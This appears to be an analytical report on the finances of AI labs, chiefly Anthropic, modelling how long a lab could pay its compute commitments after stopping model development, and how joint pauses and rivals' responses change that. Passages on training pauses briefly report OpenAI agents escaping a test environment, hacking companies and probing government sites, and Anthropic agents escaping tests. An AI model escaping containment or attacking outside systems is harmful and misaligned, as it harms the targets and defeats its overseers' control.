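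Nearly all this money came from investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, including $110.8 billion net in the first half of 2026. It still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at that point. Mowshowitz concludes that the company has spent very little of what it raised.

Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months. Interest on its cash and investments came to $2.4 billion over the same period, more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion.

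The net loss of $104 billion for the same period has little to do with the company's ability to pay its bills. About $94 billion of it is a non-cash charge for the rising value of shares that Anthropic owed to investors who had lent it money. Rubio-Licht attributes the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing, but such charges made up $21.9 billion of it.

If Anthropic paused, its new shareholders would have little power to overrule it. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But investors can refuse to buy more shares, and Anthropic's commitments after 2027 are too large to pay from its current cash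 and revenue.

### Salaries and stock

Staff cost far less than computers. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee had passed $6.6 million by mid-2026, according to Lorica. Even if employees cost an average of $1 million each, staff costs would be less than a sixth of revenue.

The third-quarter accounts allow a rough breakdown of the company's spending. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on comparing the reported operating loss with Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 15%, which leaves out stock pay and charitable contributions.

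| Third quarter of 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 billion |
| Matching employees' donations with company shares | $2.0 billion |
| Stock pay and any other charitable contributions | About $1.1 billion |
| Everything else, including salaries and cloud companies' fees | About $4.5 billion |
| Total | $17.5 billion |

If the cloud companies' fees were 6% to 10% of revenue, as a source told Axios, they made up $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion of the "everything else" row. That leaves roughly $3 billion for salaries, marketing, legal work and other expenses. Anthropic could still pay its staff if its business were much smaller.

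Stock pay uses no cash, but its value to employees depends on what they think the shares will be worth. In early December, Anthropic's shares traded 45% above their offer price, according to Forlini. If a pause caused the price to drop, employees' pay would lose value at once, even if the company had plenty of money. To keep its employees, Anthropic might have to replace some of the lost value with cash. It currently records about $1.1 billion in stock pay a quarter and could afford to replace all of it, but employees may have expected much larger gains from shares they received earlier.

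### Serving customers and building the next model

Anthropic uses computers to answer customers' requests and to develop new models. If it stopped development, it would still need enough computers to serve its customers, but it might be able to save part of what it spends on the rest.

Published figures for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 appear to conflict. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models, a total of $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of only $8.9 billion for computing and infrastructure.

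The lower total is correct, because Anthropic's computing expense was $18.8 billion over nine months and $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. The $2.4 billion for serving customers is also correct, because it leaves a gross margin of 85%, which matches the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

The $9.7 billion is therefore almost certainly the entire research and development budget, including researchers' salaries and stock pay as well as computing. Total operating costs for the half were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion and the $9.7 billion leaves $4.9 billion, a plausible amount for sales, marketing and administration.

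If serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion, about $6.5 billion, or nearly three quarters, went to development and other uses. This split is approximate because the cost of serving customers may include some support staff, and the remainder may include the cost of serving free users and of Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Anthropic's cost of serving its models fell from about 88 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2025 to about 15 cents in the first half of 2026, a margin of about 85%. Before the prospectus came out, a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had estimated a margin of 44%. The 85% figure is probably a little high, because it seems to leave out the cloud companies' fees. Subtracting those would lower it to 75–79%.

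Such a margin gives a lab room to cut prices. If Anthropic had charged half as much in the first half of 2026 for the same amount of use, its revenue of $8.1 billion would still have been more than three times its serving costs. But rivals can cut prices too, and Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margins in mind.

Development spending is harder to cut than the split suggests, because Anthropic has already ordered the computers and must pay for much of that capacity even if it trains nothing on it. A pause would quickly end the need for expensive short-term rentals and free the remaining capacity for customers. Anthropic would save on the long contracts only if it could delay them, cancel them or pass the capacity to someone else.

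### Whether a model earns back its cost

A developer has to recover the cost of developing each new model before a better one replaces it. For Anthropic, the bulk of that period now lasts about six months, judging by the age of the models that bring in its revenue.

The models Anthropic sold in early 2026 seem to have passed this test easily. The company had about $13.9 billion of first-half revenue left after the cost of serving customers. All of its computing in the first nine months of 2025, when it was developing many of those models, cost $4.4 billion. This comparison leaves out researchers' pay and the last quarter of 2025, but the difference is large enough to cover both.

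The models that followed cost more to develop. Suppose the $9.7 billion research budget for the first half of 2026 paid for the models that Anthropic sold in the third quarter. If serving customers still took 15% of revenue, about $14.4 billion remained from the quarter, enough to cover the whole budget. If Anthropic also needed all $5.0 billion of its short-term computing to serve customers, $9.4 billion remained, and recovering the budget took slightly more than three months. Neither calculation includes sales and administrative costs.

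These models repaid their cost so fast because demand was growing rapidly. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. If revenue stops growing while each generation costs more to develop, a model could fail to repay its cost even if customers like it.

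A lab that stopped developing models would no longer face this test, and its profits might rise for a while. Lorica similarly says that cutting research could improve margins temporarily but give competitors an opening. How long the higher profits lasted would depend on how quickly customers left and how much unused computing capacity the lab had to pay for.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has a similar amount of money but is spending it much faster. It is privately held, so its figures come from leaks and anonymous sources. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises audited accounts for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

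Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's operating margin at about −122% for the first quarter of 2026, an operating loss of about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. The table compares the two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion |
| Operating loss, first quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | About $7 billion |
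| Cash flow in 2026 | $6.6 billion surplus from operations in nine months | $45 billion expected outflow for the year |
| Money held | $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, end of September | About $130 billion, early December |

The cash flow figures are not fully comparable. Cash burn usually includes equipment spending, while Anthropic's surplus includes only cash from operations. Augment also cautions that the two companies may define their results differently. Still, the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

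At this year's spending rate of $45 billion, OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years without new investment. That rate may rise, since it is already higher than the company had expected. OpenAI has also signed large computing contracts, and some of those payments will grow over time.

Forlini, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. At its current rate of spending, $20 billion would last OpenAI about five months. Slower revenue growth may be one reason for the difficulty, but investors may also have been worried about AI companies in general, whose shares had been falling. OpenAI was still releasing new models and its revenue had been flat for only two months, so investors may lose confidence in a lab well before its customers leave.

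## A projection of revenue after a lab stops improving its models

Anthropic's accounts contain most of the numbers needed to estimate how long a lab could pay its bills after it stopped improving its models, but they can't show how fast its revenue would fall. The projection below is this report's own illustration and tries a range of rates of decline. It assumes that Anthropic released its last new model by the end of September 2026 and honoured every contract it had signed, while its rivals kept releasing new models. In reality, Anthropic has kept releasing models too.

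### The half-life formula

The simplest assumption is that revenue falls by the same percentage every month:

revenue after t months = starting revenue × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the revenue half-life in months. Starting revenue is $67.8 billion a year, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. With a half-life of 12 months, revenue would fall to $33.9 billion a year after 12 months and $17.0 billion after 24.

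The lab would earn more than $33.9 billion in the first year, because the decline is gradual. Its total revenue over the first T months is:

total = starting revenue × (h/12) / 0.693 × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

When h and T are both 12, this gives 67.8 / 0.693 × 0.5, or $48.9 billion.

| Half-life | Revenue lost each month | First-year revenue | Second-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.9% | $36.7 billion | $9.2 billion |
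| 12 months | 5.6% | $48.9 billion | $24.5 billion |
| 24 months | 2.8% | $57.3 billion | $40.5 billion |

### Growth, price cuts and a widening gap

A lab's revenue is the total use of AI models, multiplied by the lab's share of that use and by its average price. If all three change at steady rates, the half-life is given by:

1/h = 1/s + 1/p − 1/d

In this projection, the lab's share halves every s months, its price halves every p months, and total use doubles every d months. Suppose the share halves every 12 months and prices don't change. If total use doubles every 24 months, revenue halves every 24 months. If total use doubles every 12 months, revenue stays level, and if it doubles faster than that, revenue grows despite the falling share.

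Price cuts would speed up the decline. Lower prices reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, about 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. Cuts of that size every quarter would halve revenue in about five years on their own, and would shorten a 12-month half-life to 10 months. A lab with an ageing model would probably have to cut prices faster than that.

The formula also assumes a constant half-life, whereas the stay-or-leave formula implied small losses at first and larger ones later. Under a pattern like that, revenue might fall to half its initial level after 12 months but to a sixteenth, instead of a quarter, after 24. First-year revenue would then be $55 billion instead of $49 billion, and second-year revenue $16 billion instead of $24 billion. The two-year totals are almost the same, but the first-year revenue would make the lab's prospects look much better than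 they were.

### Evidence for fast and slow loss

The main evidence for a half-life near six months is how quickly customers adopt new models. Menlo's 2025 survey gives a half-life of just under six months if every customer who upgraded to a newer model from the same lab would otherwise have left for a rival. Anthropic's accounts also show that most of its revenue comes from models less than about six months old, and that most of it comes from customers large enough to profit from testing a rival.

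Few contracts would slow these customers down. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) reported that IT teams were avoiding long-term commitments to any one model. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely rose between July and September, only a few months after its fastest growth. But Anthropic's revenue only stopped growing, whereas in the six-month case revenue would have to fall by 11% every month.

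Surveys of actual switching, payment records and studies of code changes point to slower loss. The same Menlo survey gave a half-life of about six years when counting only customers who changed labs. Businesses on Ramp cancelled at about 4% a month, which implies a half-life between 12 and 24 months. Most of the developers in Kim's study stayed with their lab even when a shutdown forced them to change their code. Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher at the end of the quarter that Mowshowitz describes as a rough patch for its models.

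All of this evidence for a slower decline comes from labs that were still releasing models, which is a reason to set the upper end of the range at 24 months instead of six years. A half-life longer than Ramp's 17 months is still plausible, because Ramp counts every small account that closes, while customers who stay may spend more. The 12-month case is a convenient middle value that no study has measured.

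### Revenue against commitments

Anthropic's contracts require $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. With a 12-month half-life, first-year revenue would fall $20.9 billion short of that.

The shortfall would be much larger in the second year. The commitments due from then until the end of 2030, spread evenly, come to $116.2 billion a year. Revenue would cover only $24.5 billion of that in the second year, bringing the total shortfall over the two years to about $113 billion.

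Salaries, cloud companies' fees and other costs outside the commitments add about $18 billion a year. The fees would shrink with sales, but the lab might have to replace some stock pay with cash, so the projection keeps this figure constant.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The base offering in its November share sale was worth about $81 billion, and the underwriters bought extra shares. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public offering, including those extra shares, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Adding both amounts to the September balance gives $249.5 billion before fees.

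| Year after the stop, 12-month half-life | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $48.9 billion | $24.5 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Commitments | $69.8 billion | $116.2 billion | $116.2 billion |
| Other costs | $18.0 billion | $18.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Shortfall | $38.9 billion | $109.8 billion | $122.0 billion |
| Money left, with the share sale | $210.6 billion | $100.8 billion | None |
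| Money left, without it | $93.0 billion | None | None |

A later filing raised the commitments slightly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic now owes $70.7 billion in the first year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. With those figures, the money would run out about a week earlier.

### When the money runs out

The next table gives the month in which the lab would run out of money, with the number of months since the stop in brackets. The columns without the share sale apply to a similar lab that stopped before raising the money. In the last row, revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year indefinitely.

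| Half-life | Commitments only, no share sale | Commitments only, with share sale | All costs, no share sale | All costs, with share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Sep 2028 (23) | Sep 2029 (36) | May 2028 (20) | Apr 2029 (31) |
| 12 months | Dec 2028 (26) | Jan 2030 (40) | Aug 2028 (22) | Jul 2029 (34) |
| 24 months | Apr 2029 (30) | Jul 2030 (45) | Oct 2028 (25) | Dec 2029 (38) |
| No decline | Jun 2030 (44) | After 2030 | Jun 2029 (32) | After 2030 |

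With all costs included, the share sale makes the lab's money last about a year longer. Quadrupling the half-life adds only five to seven months. Even if the lab lost none of its current revenue, it would have only about $14 billion of its $249.5 billion left at the end of 2030.

These dates don't account for taxes, interest on the lab's cash, or borrowing. Anthropic's unused $14.8 billion credit line would cover about six weeks of losses at the rate projected for mid-2029, if the banks still let it borrow.

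Anthropic's suppliers have offered more, with up to $20 billion from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Amazon's on reaching milestones for computing capacity. The full $35 billion would last a little over three months, although Google's part may have shrunk by up to $10 billion because Google bought shares in November.

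A revenue target measured over the previous twelve months might not block Google's money immediately. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. In the 12-month case, it would earn $49 billion in the following year, so its twelve-month total would be higher even though its current revenue had halved. But the targets may rise over time, and a lender could see the decline coming.

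In practice, a lab would be in trouble well before it ran out of money, because suppliers and employees could use the same accounts to work out when that would happen.

### If the market keeps growing

None of the cases so far allows for revenue growth after the lab stops improving its models. Early growth is quite possible, because many companies are still learning to use existing models, and some of them would choose an older model from a lab they know.

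*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, describes one way growth might slow as the industry matures. Revenue would triple in one year, double in the next, then grow by 50% and later by 20% to 30% a year. The projection in this section assumes that total spending on AI models follows that path, with 25% growth from the fourth year, and that the share going to a lab that has stopped improving its models halves every 12 months.

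The lab's revenue would rise by half in the first year, from a rate of $67.8 billion to $101.7 billion. It would stay there for the second year, then fall to $76.3 billion by the end of the third. The lab would then have an eighth of its original market share but more revenue than when it stopped improving its models. Its money would last beyond 2030, or until June 2030 without the share sale.

For almost two years, managers would see little reason in this lab's accounts to think that stopping had been a mistake. They also couldn't tell from the accounts how much depends on the market. If the lab's share halved every six months, revenue would fall from the start and the money would run out after about three years, only a few months later than it would without market growth.

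The projection also assumes steep growth, with the market becoming nine times as large in three years. You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI companies together were earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, so spending would have to reach roughly $1.6 trillion a year by 2029.

Recent figures for Anthropic allow a very wide range of revenue projections. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the November filing, calculates two for a company that carries on as normal. Revenue over the next four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace.

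With a 12-month half-life, first-year revenue would be about $59 billion on the slower path and $129 billion on the faster one. On the slower path, the extra revenue would keep the lab going for less than two months longer than in the original 12-month case. On the faster path, the lab would cover its first-year costs with about $41 billion to spare. The difference between the two paths is larger than the difference between a six-month and a 24-month half-life.

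### The inputs that matter most

The table below shows the effect of halving or doubling one input while the others stay the same. The starting point is the 12-month case with all costs and the share sale, in which the money lasts 34 months.

| Input | Original value | Months of money if halved | Months of money if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly commitments after the first year | $116.2 billion | More than 51 | 23 |
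| Money at the start | $249.5 billion | 22 | More than 51 |
| Starting revenue | $67.8 billion | 30 | 42 |
| Other costs | $18 billion | 37 | 30 |
| Revenue half-life | 12 months | 31 | 38 |

How long the lab's money lasts depends far more on its commitments and cash than on the half-life of its revenue. By the second year, revenue in the 12-month case covers only about a fifth of the commitments, so even a large change in how fast revenue falls makes little difference. Starting from Anthropic's October run rate of about $81 billion would add less than two months.

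The results also depend on when the commitments fall due. Cape Fear Advisors' chart shows payments on one large group of long-term contracts rising from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. Spreading the total evenly therefore probably overstates what the lab owes in its second year and understates what it owes later. If payments instead rose steadily from $70 billion a year, with the same total by the end of 2030, the money would last 37 months.

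### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic might not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion covers contracts that someone can still end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or getting a permit. Cape Fear Advisors notes that only $4.3 billion of this is due in the first year.

Suppose all the conditional contracts fell through, and that the same share of their payments was due before 2031 as for the other contracts. The yearly bill after the first year would drop from $116 billion to about $87 billion, and the money would last 41 months instead of 34. The lab could not choose this outcome on its own, because many of the conditions concern its suppliers. But some suppliers plan to borrow against their contracts with Anthropic, and lenders might refuse once Anthropic's revenue was falling. The contracts might then lapse without the lab cancelling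 them.

The three big cloud contracts are much firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $34 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. In the 12-month case, the lab's entire revenue would fall to that level after one year.

Zinner explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic could not end the agreements because its sales fell.

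Anthropic could save money by ending its arrangement with SpaceXAI, but the projection may already include most of that saving. The capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Longer-term and conditional contracts account for about $50 billion of the first year's $69.8 billion. The remaining $20 billion would cover six or seven months of SpaceXAI's capacity, which suggests that the official total is based on Anthropic leaving soon after it can. A lab that stayed for the full year would owe more than the projection includes.

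The official total also leaves out some likely spending. Anthropic has agreed to buy more capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. If the lab had to pay the middle of that range in equal yearly amounts, its money would run out after 30 months.

### Profitable customers and unaffordable contracts

The lab in this projection would run out of money even though it made a good profit on almost every customer it still had. At Anthropic's first-half costs, it would spend about 15 cents on computing to serve customers for each dollar of revenue. Over two years in the 12-month case, it would bring in $73 billion of revenue and need about $11 billion of computing to serve its customers. But its contracts would require it to buy $186 billion of computing over the same period, about 17 times as much.

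If the same lab could pay only for the computing its customers used, its revenue would cover its other costs for about 20 months after it stopped improving its models. After that, it could draw on its savings of $249.5 billion, which would cover other costs of $18 billion a year for almost 14 years even with no revenue. Price cuts would shorten the profitable period because the cost of serving each customer wouldn't fall with the price.

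Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same danger for a company that keeps growing but orders too much computing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he considered buying $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027, in the hope that revenue would reach the same level. He said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion.

Amodei said Anthropic had left itself a margin for error, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. EconoTimes reports that he had described this margin in December 2025, saying the company planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company that can meet its commitments when growth is slow could still miss them if revenue shrank. Anthropic has also signed many of its largest contracts since that December, so the old margin may no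 longer apply.

### Published forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a month-by-month revenue forecast for a single lab that stops improving its models. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how much benefit does a pause pace cost us* asks a broader question, what the world would lose per unit of time if frontier training stopped or slowed heavily, and its author had not seen great analysis of that either. A few people have given shorter answers to the question about a single lab.

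The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made the most pessimistic projection. He told Amodei that a lab that didn't train its next model would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins. Amodei did not dispute the figure, and had already said that a lab serving only its current models would have no demand because it would fall behind.

Amodei's simplified example can help test the two-month figure. An imaginary lab spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half of that computing to serve customers, who bring in $150 billion, and the other half for training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If the lab stopped training but still had to pay for all its computing, it would start losing money once revenue had fallen by a third. That would take seven months if revenue had a 12-month half-life and three and a half months if it had a six-month one. For losses to start after two months,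 the half-life would have to be about 3.4 months.

That is faster than almost any of the evidence supports. The exception is the rate at which OpenRouter users leave individual models, but many of those users were only moving to a newer version. Patel was talking about margins, however, which a lab could lose quickly if it had to match a rival's price cuts, even if its customers stayed.

You and Bye are much more optimistic, but they consider a halt in model progress at every lab. They write that revenue would then almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models. When only one lab stops, its rivals can take that growth with better models. You and Bye's forecast therefore supports the growth assumption in the projection but not a long half-life for the lab's share.

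Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) consider a longer period in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. In the scenario they think most likely, switching costs persist and today's leading companies may keep their position even when better alternatives appear. That would imply a half-life of several years. They compare this with Google's position in search, but a company that pays for search advertising doesn't have a token bill it can cut by sending the same work elsewhere.

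Investment forecasts generally assume that a lab keeps releasing models. Rolfes's PitchBook report, which predates Anthropic's public accounts, gave a pessimistic range of $150 billion to $200 billion for the company's revenue in 2030. In the 12-month case, the stopped lab would earn about $5 billion that year. Revenue in Rolfes's range would cover Anthropic's average yearly commitment of $116 billion, though not necessarily its other costs. To meet its contracts, Anthropic would therefore need revenue close to what Rolfes considered a bad outcome for a lab that kept releasing models.

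## How the kind of stop and the response of rivals change the loss

The projection is for a lab that never releases a better model again while its rivals keep improving theirs. Labs have so far made shorter or narrower stops, and several labs want to stop together. The revenue a lab loses by stopping depends on how far its models fall behind its rivals' in capability.

The formula for staying or leaving allows a rough comparison. Suppose a lab starts level with its rivals, whose best model then improves by one unit every three months. Suppose also that if the lab halts training, it still has one finished model to release, worth one unit of improvement.

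| Kind of stop | Widest gap within a year | Share staying, switching cost 1 | Share staying, switching cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release comes six weeks late | 0.5 | 62% | 97% |
| No releases for a year, research continues | 4 | 5% | 50% |
| No training of stronger models for a year | 3 | 12% | 73% |
| All leading labs halt for a year | 0 | 73% | 98% |

When a single lab stops for a year, it can close the gap with one release if it continued its research. If it stopped training, it is still three units behind when it resumes and needs months to build a competitive model.

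### Stops by a single lab

Short delays seem to cost little. OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model less than four weeks later, and Astra sold well. Anthropic disclosed its own delay on November 30. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes a delay in training, while AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a delayed release. It is too early to see any effect on Anthropic's sales.

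Long halts to releases have no good precedent. The closest is from Anthropic's early years, when Dario Amodei led the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz to believe that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about the model of that name. Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment.

A lab that stops releasing models but continues its research still pays for that research while its sales weaken. It also still faces risks that arise inside the lab, which holding back a release does not prevent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

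OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

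OpenAI paused training again in September and expects further pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). ChatGPT and the public API kept running as normal (北京商报, 2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). Customers therefore notice nothing when a training halt begins. The revenue loss comes later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale. Anthropic also paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

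### A halt by all the leading labs

If every leading lab stopped, no customer could get a better model by leaving. Customers might still switch for price, reliability or better tools, but each lab would both gain and lose customers this way. Total spending could keep growing, as You and Bye expect after such a halt.

Under the agreement, revenue is most vulnerable to falling prices because of competition from open models. OpenAI expects these models to "increasingly approach today's frontier". In early 2025, the best open models were about 13 weeks behind the frontier on a science test. If their makers stayed outside the agreement, customers might be able to rent a model nearly as capable as a frozen Claude or GPT within months, at a much lower price.

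A wider agreement would slow this down. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei supports a pause only if it is verifiable and includes China. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models. If they joined, existing open models would stay available and companies would keep competing to host them cheaply, but no new open model would catch up with the closed ones.

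Price cuts alone could undo much of the benefit of a joint halt for a lab with large computing contracts. Suppose the projected lab kept all its customers in a joint halt and their usage held steady, but open models forced it to halve its prices at the start. Its revenue would be $33.9 billion a year, and its money would run out after about 35 months, compared with 34 months if it stopped alone and its revenue halved every 12 months. The lab would need more usage or smaller contracts to benefit much from its rivals stopping too.

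### What a lab could do to soften the loss

Before stopping, a lab could sign more customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spends. Anthropic already gives discounts to customers who sign such contracts. If customers providing a third of the projected lab's revenue had promised to keep paying the same amount for three years, its money would last about four months longer, ignoring the discounts. But customers who signed just before the lab announced a pause might feel deceived.

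Cutting prices is easier and keeps customers, but it doesn't preserve revenue. Anthropic's margins are large enough for it to halve prices, but usage would have to double to bring in the same revenue, and none of the studies of price sensitivity suggests a response nearly that large. Kahn notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists having to lower token prices as a business risk.

Better tools could make an unchanged model more useful. Cursor built a large business mostly on other companies' models, so customers will pay for a good product without a new model. But a lab that paused for safety might not have the engineers to spare. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own agents escaped from tests. Better tools can also make an agent more capable, which may be what the lab was worried about.

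Reselling computing capacity would help far more. In the 12-month case, if the lab resold at half price the capacity its customers didn't need, it would recover about $87 billion in two years, and its money would last beyond 2030. SpaceXAI, which rents capacity to Anthropic while competing with it, is a partial precedent.

If one lab stopped alone and tried to resell its computing capacity, the most likely buyers would be rival labs, which could use it to train stronger models. The lab's contracts may also not allow resale. In a joint halt, every lab would have spare capacity and few would want to buy it. Renegotiating contracts with suppliers might work better in that case, since suppliers would face the same problem with all their largest customers. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them some reason to accept later payments rather than a default.

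A lab could also raise money to pay for a pause. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and investors still paid the company $117.6 billion for shares in November. But they were buying into a company that planned to keep growing, so the sale is poor evidence that they would finance a pause. The PitchBook analyst Morningstar interviewed told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit sales. The projected lab would lose $122 billion in its third year, more than the November sale raised.

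### Why labs want to move together

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic didn't cite lost revenue, and it said it had adopted its existing safeguards at reasonable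 cost.

Competition is more prominent in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

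Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It would lose the fewest customers in this case, because its model would still be the best on sale. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. That could open a real gap with its rivals, but only until Anthropic matched the safety measures they had already shown to be possible.

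Labs began asking more openly for a joint slowdown in the summer. In June, Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the company's research institute expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

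OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November he proposed industry-wide limits, measured by how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later, arguing that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

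Those omissions matter more if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a joint halt to a race. An agreement then needs penalties, because a lab gains by breaking it. But if each lab would rather stop once it knows the others have, reliable checks might be enough. Anthropic's statements suggest that it sees itself in the second situation, though neither its rivals nor a government can be sure of that.

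Governments are another obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* compares the proposal to a very complex form of arms control. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

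### What critics say

Some critics doubt the labs' sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and added that Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). When OpenAI published policy proposals in April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them a real improvement but pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly rules (Fortune, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026).

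The newsletter Memorandum calls Anthropic's reasoning coherent, but says that every participant in every arms race has used it to explain why they could not stop. A lab can use the argument whether or not it is true, and it always supports the choice that earns the lab more money. The argument may still be right, but this is a reason to ask for evidence. OpenAI has paused training and shelved a finished model, which shows that a lab will sometimes accept a commercial cost without an agreement.

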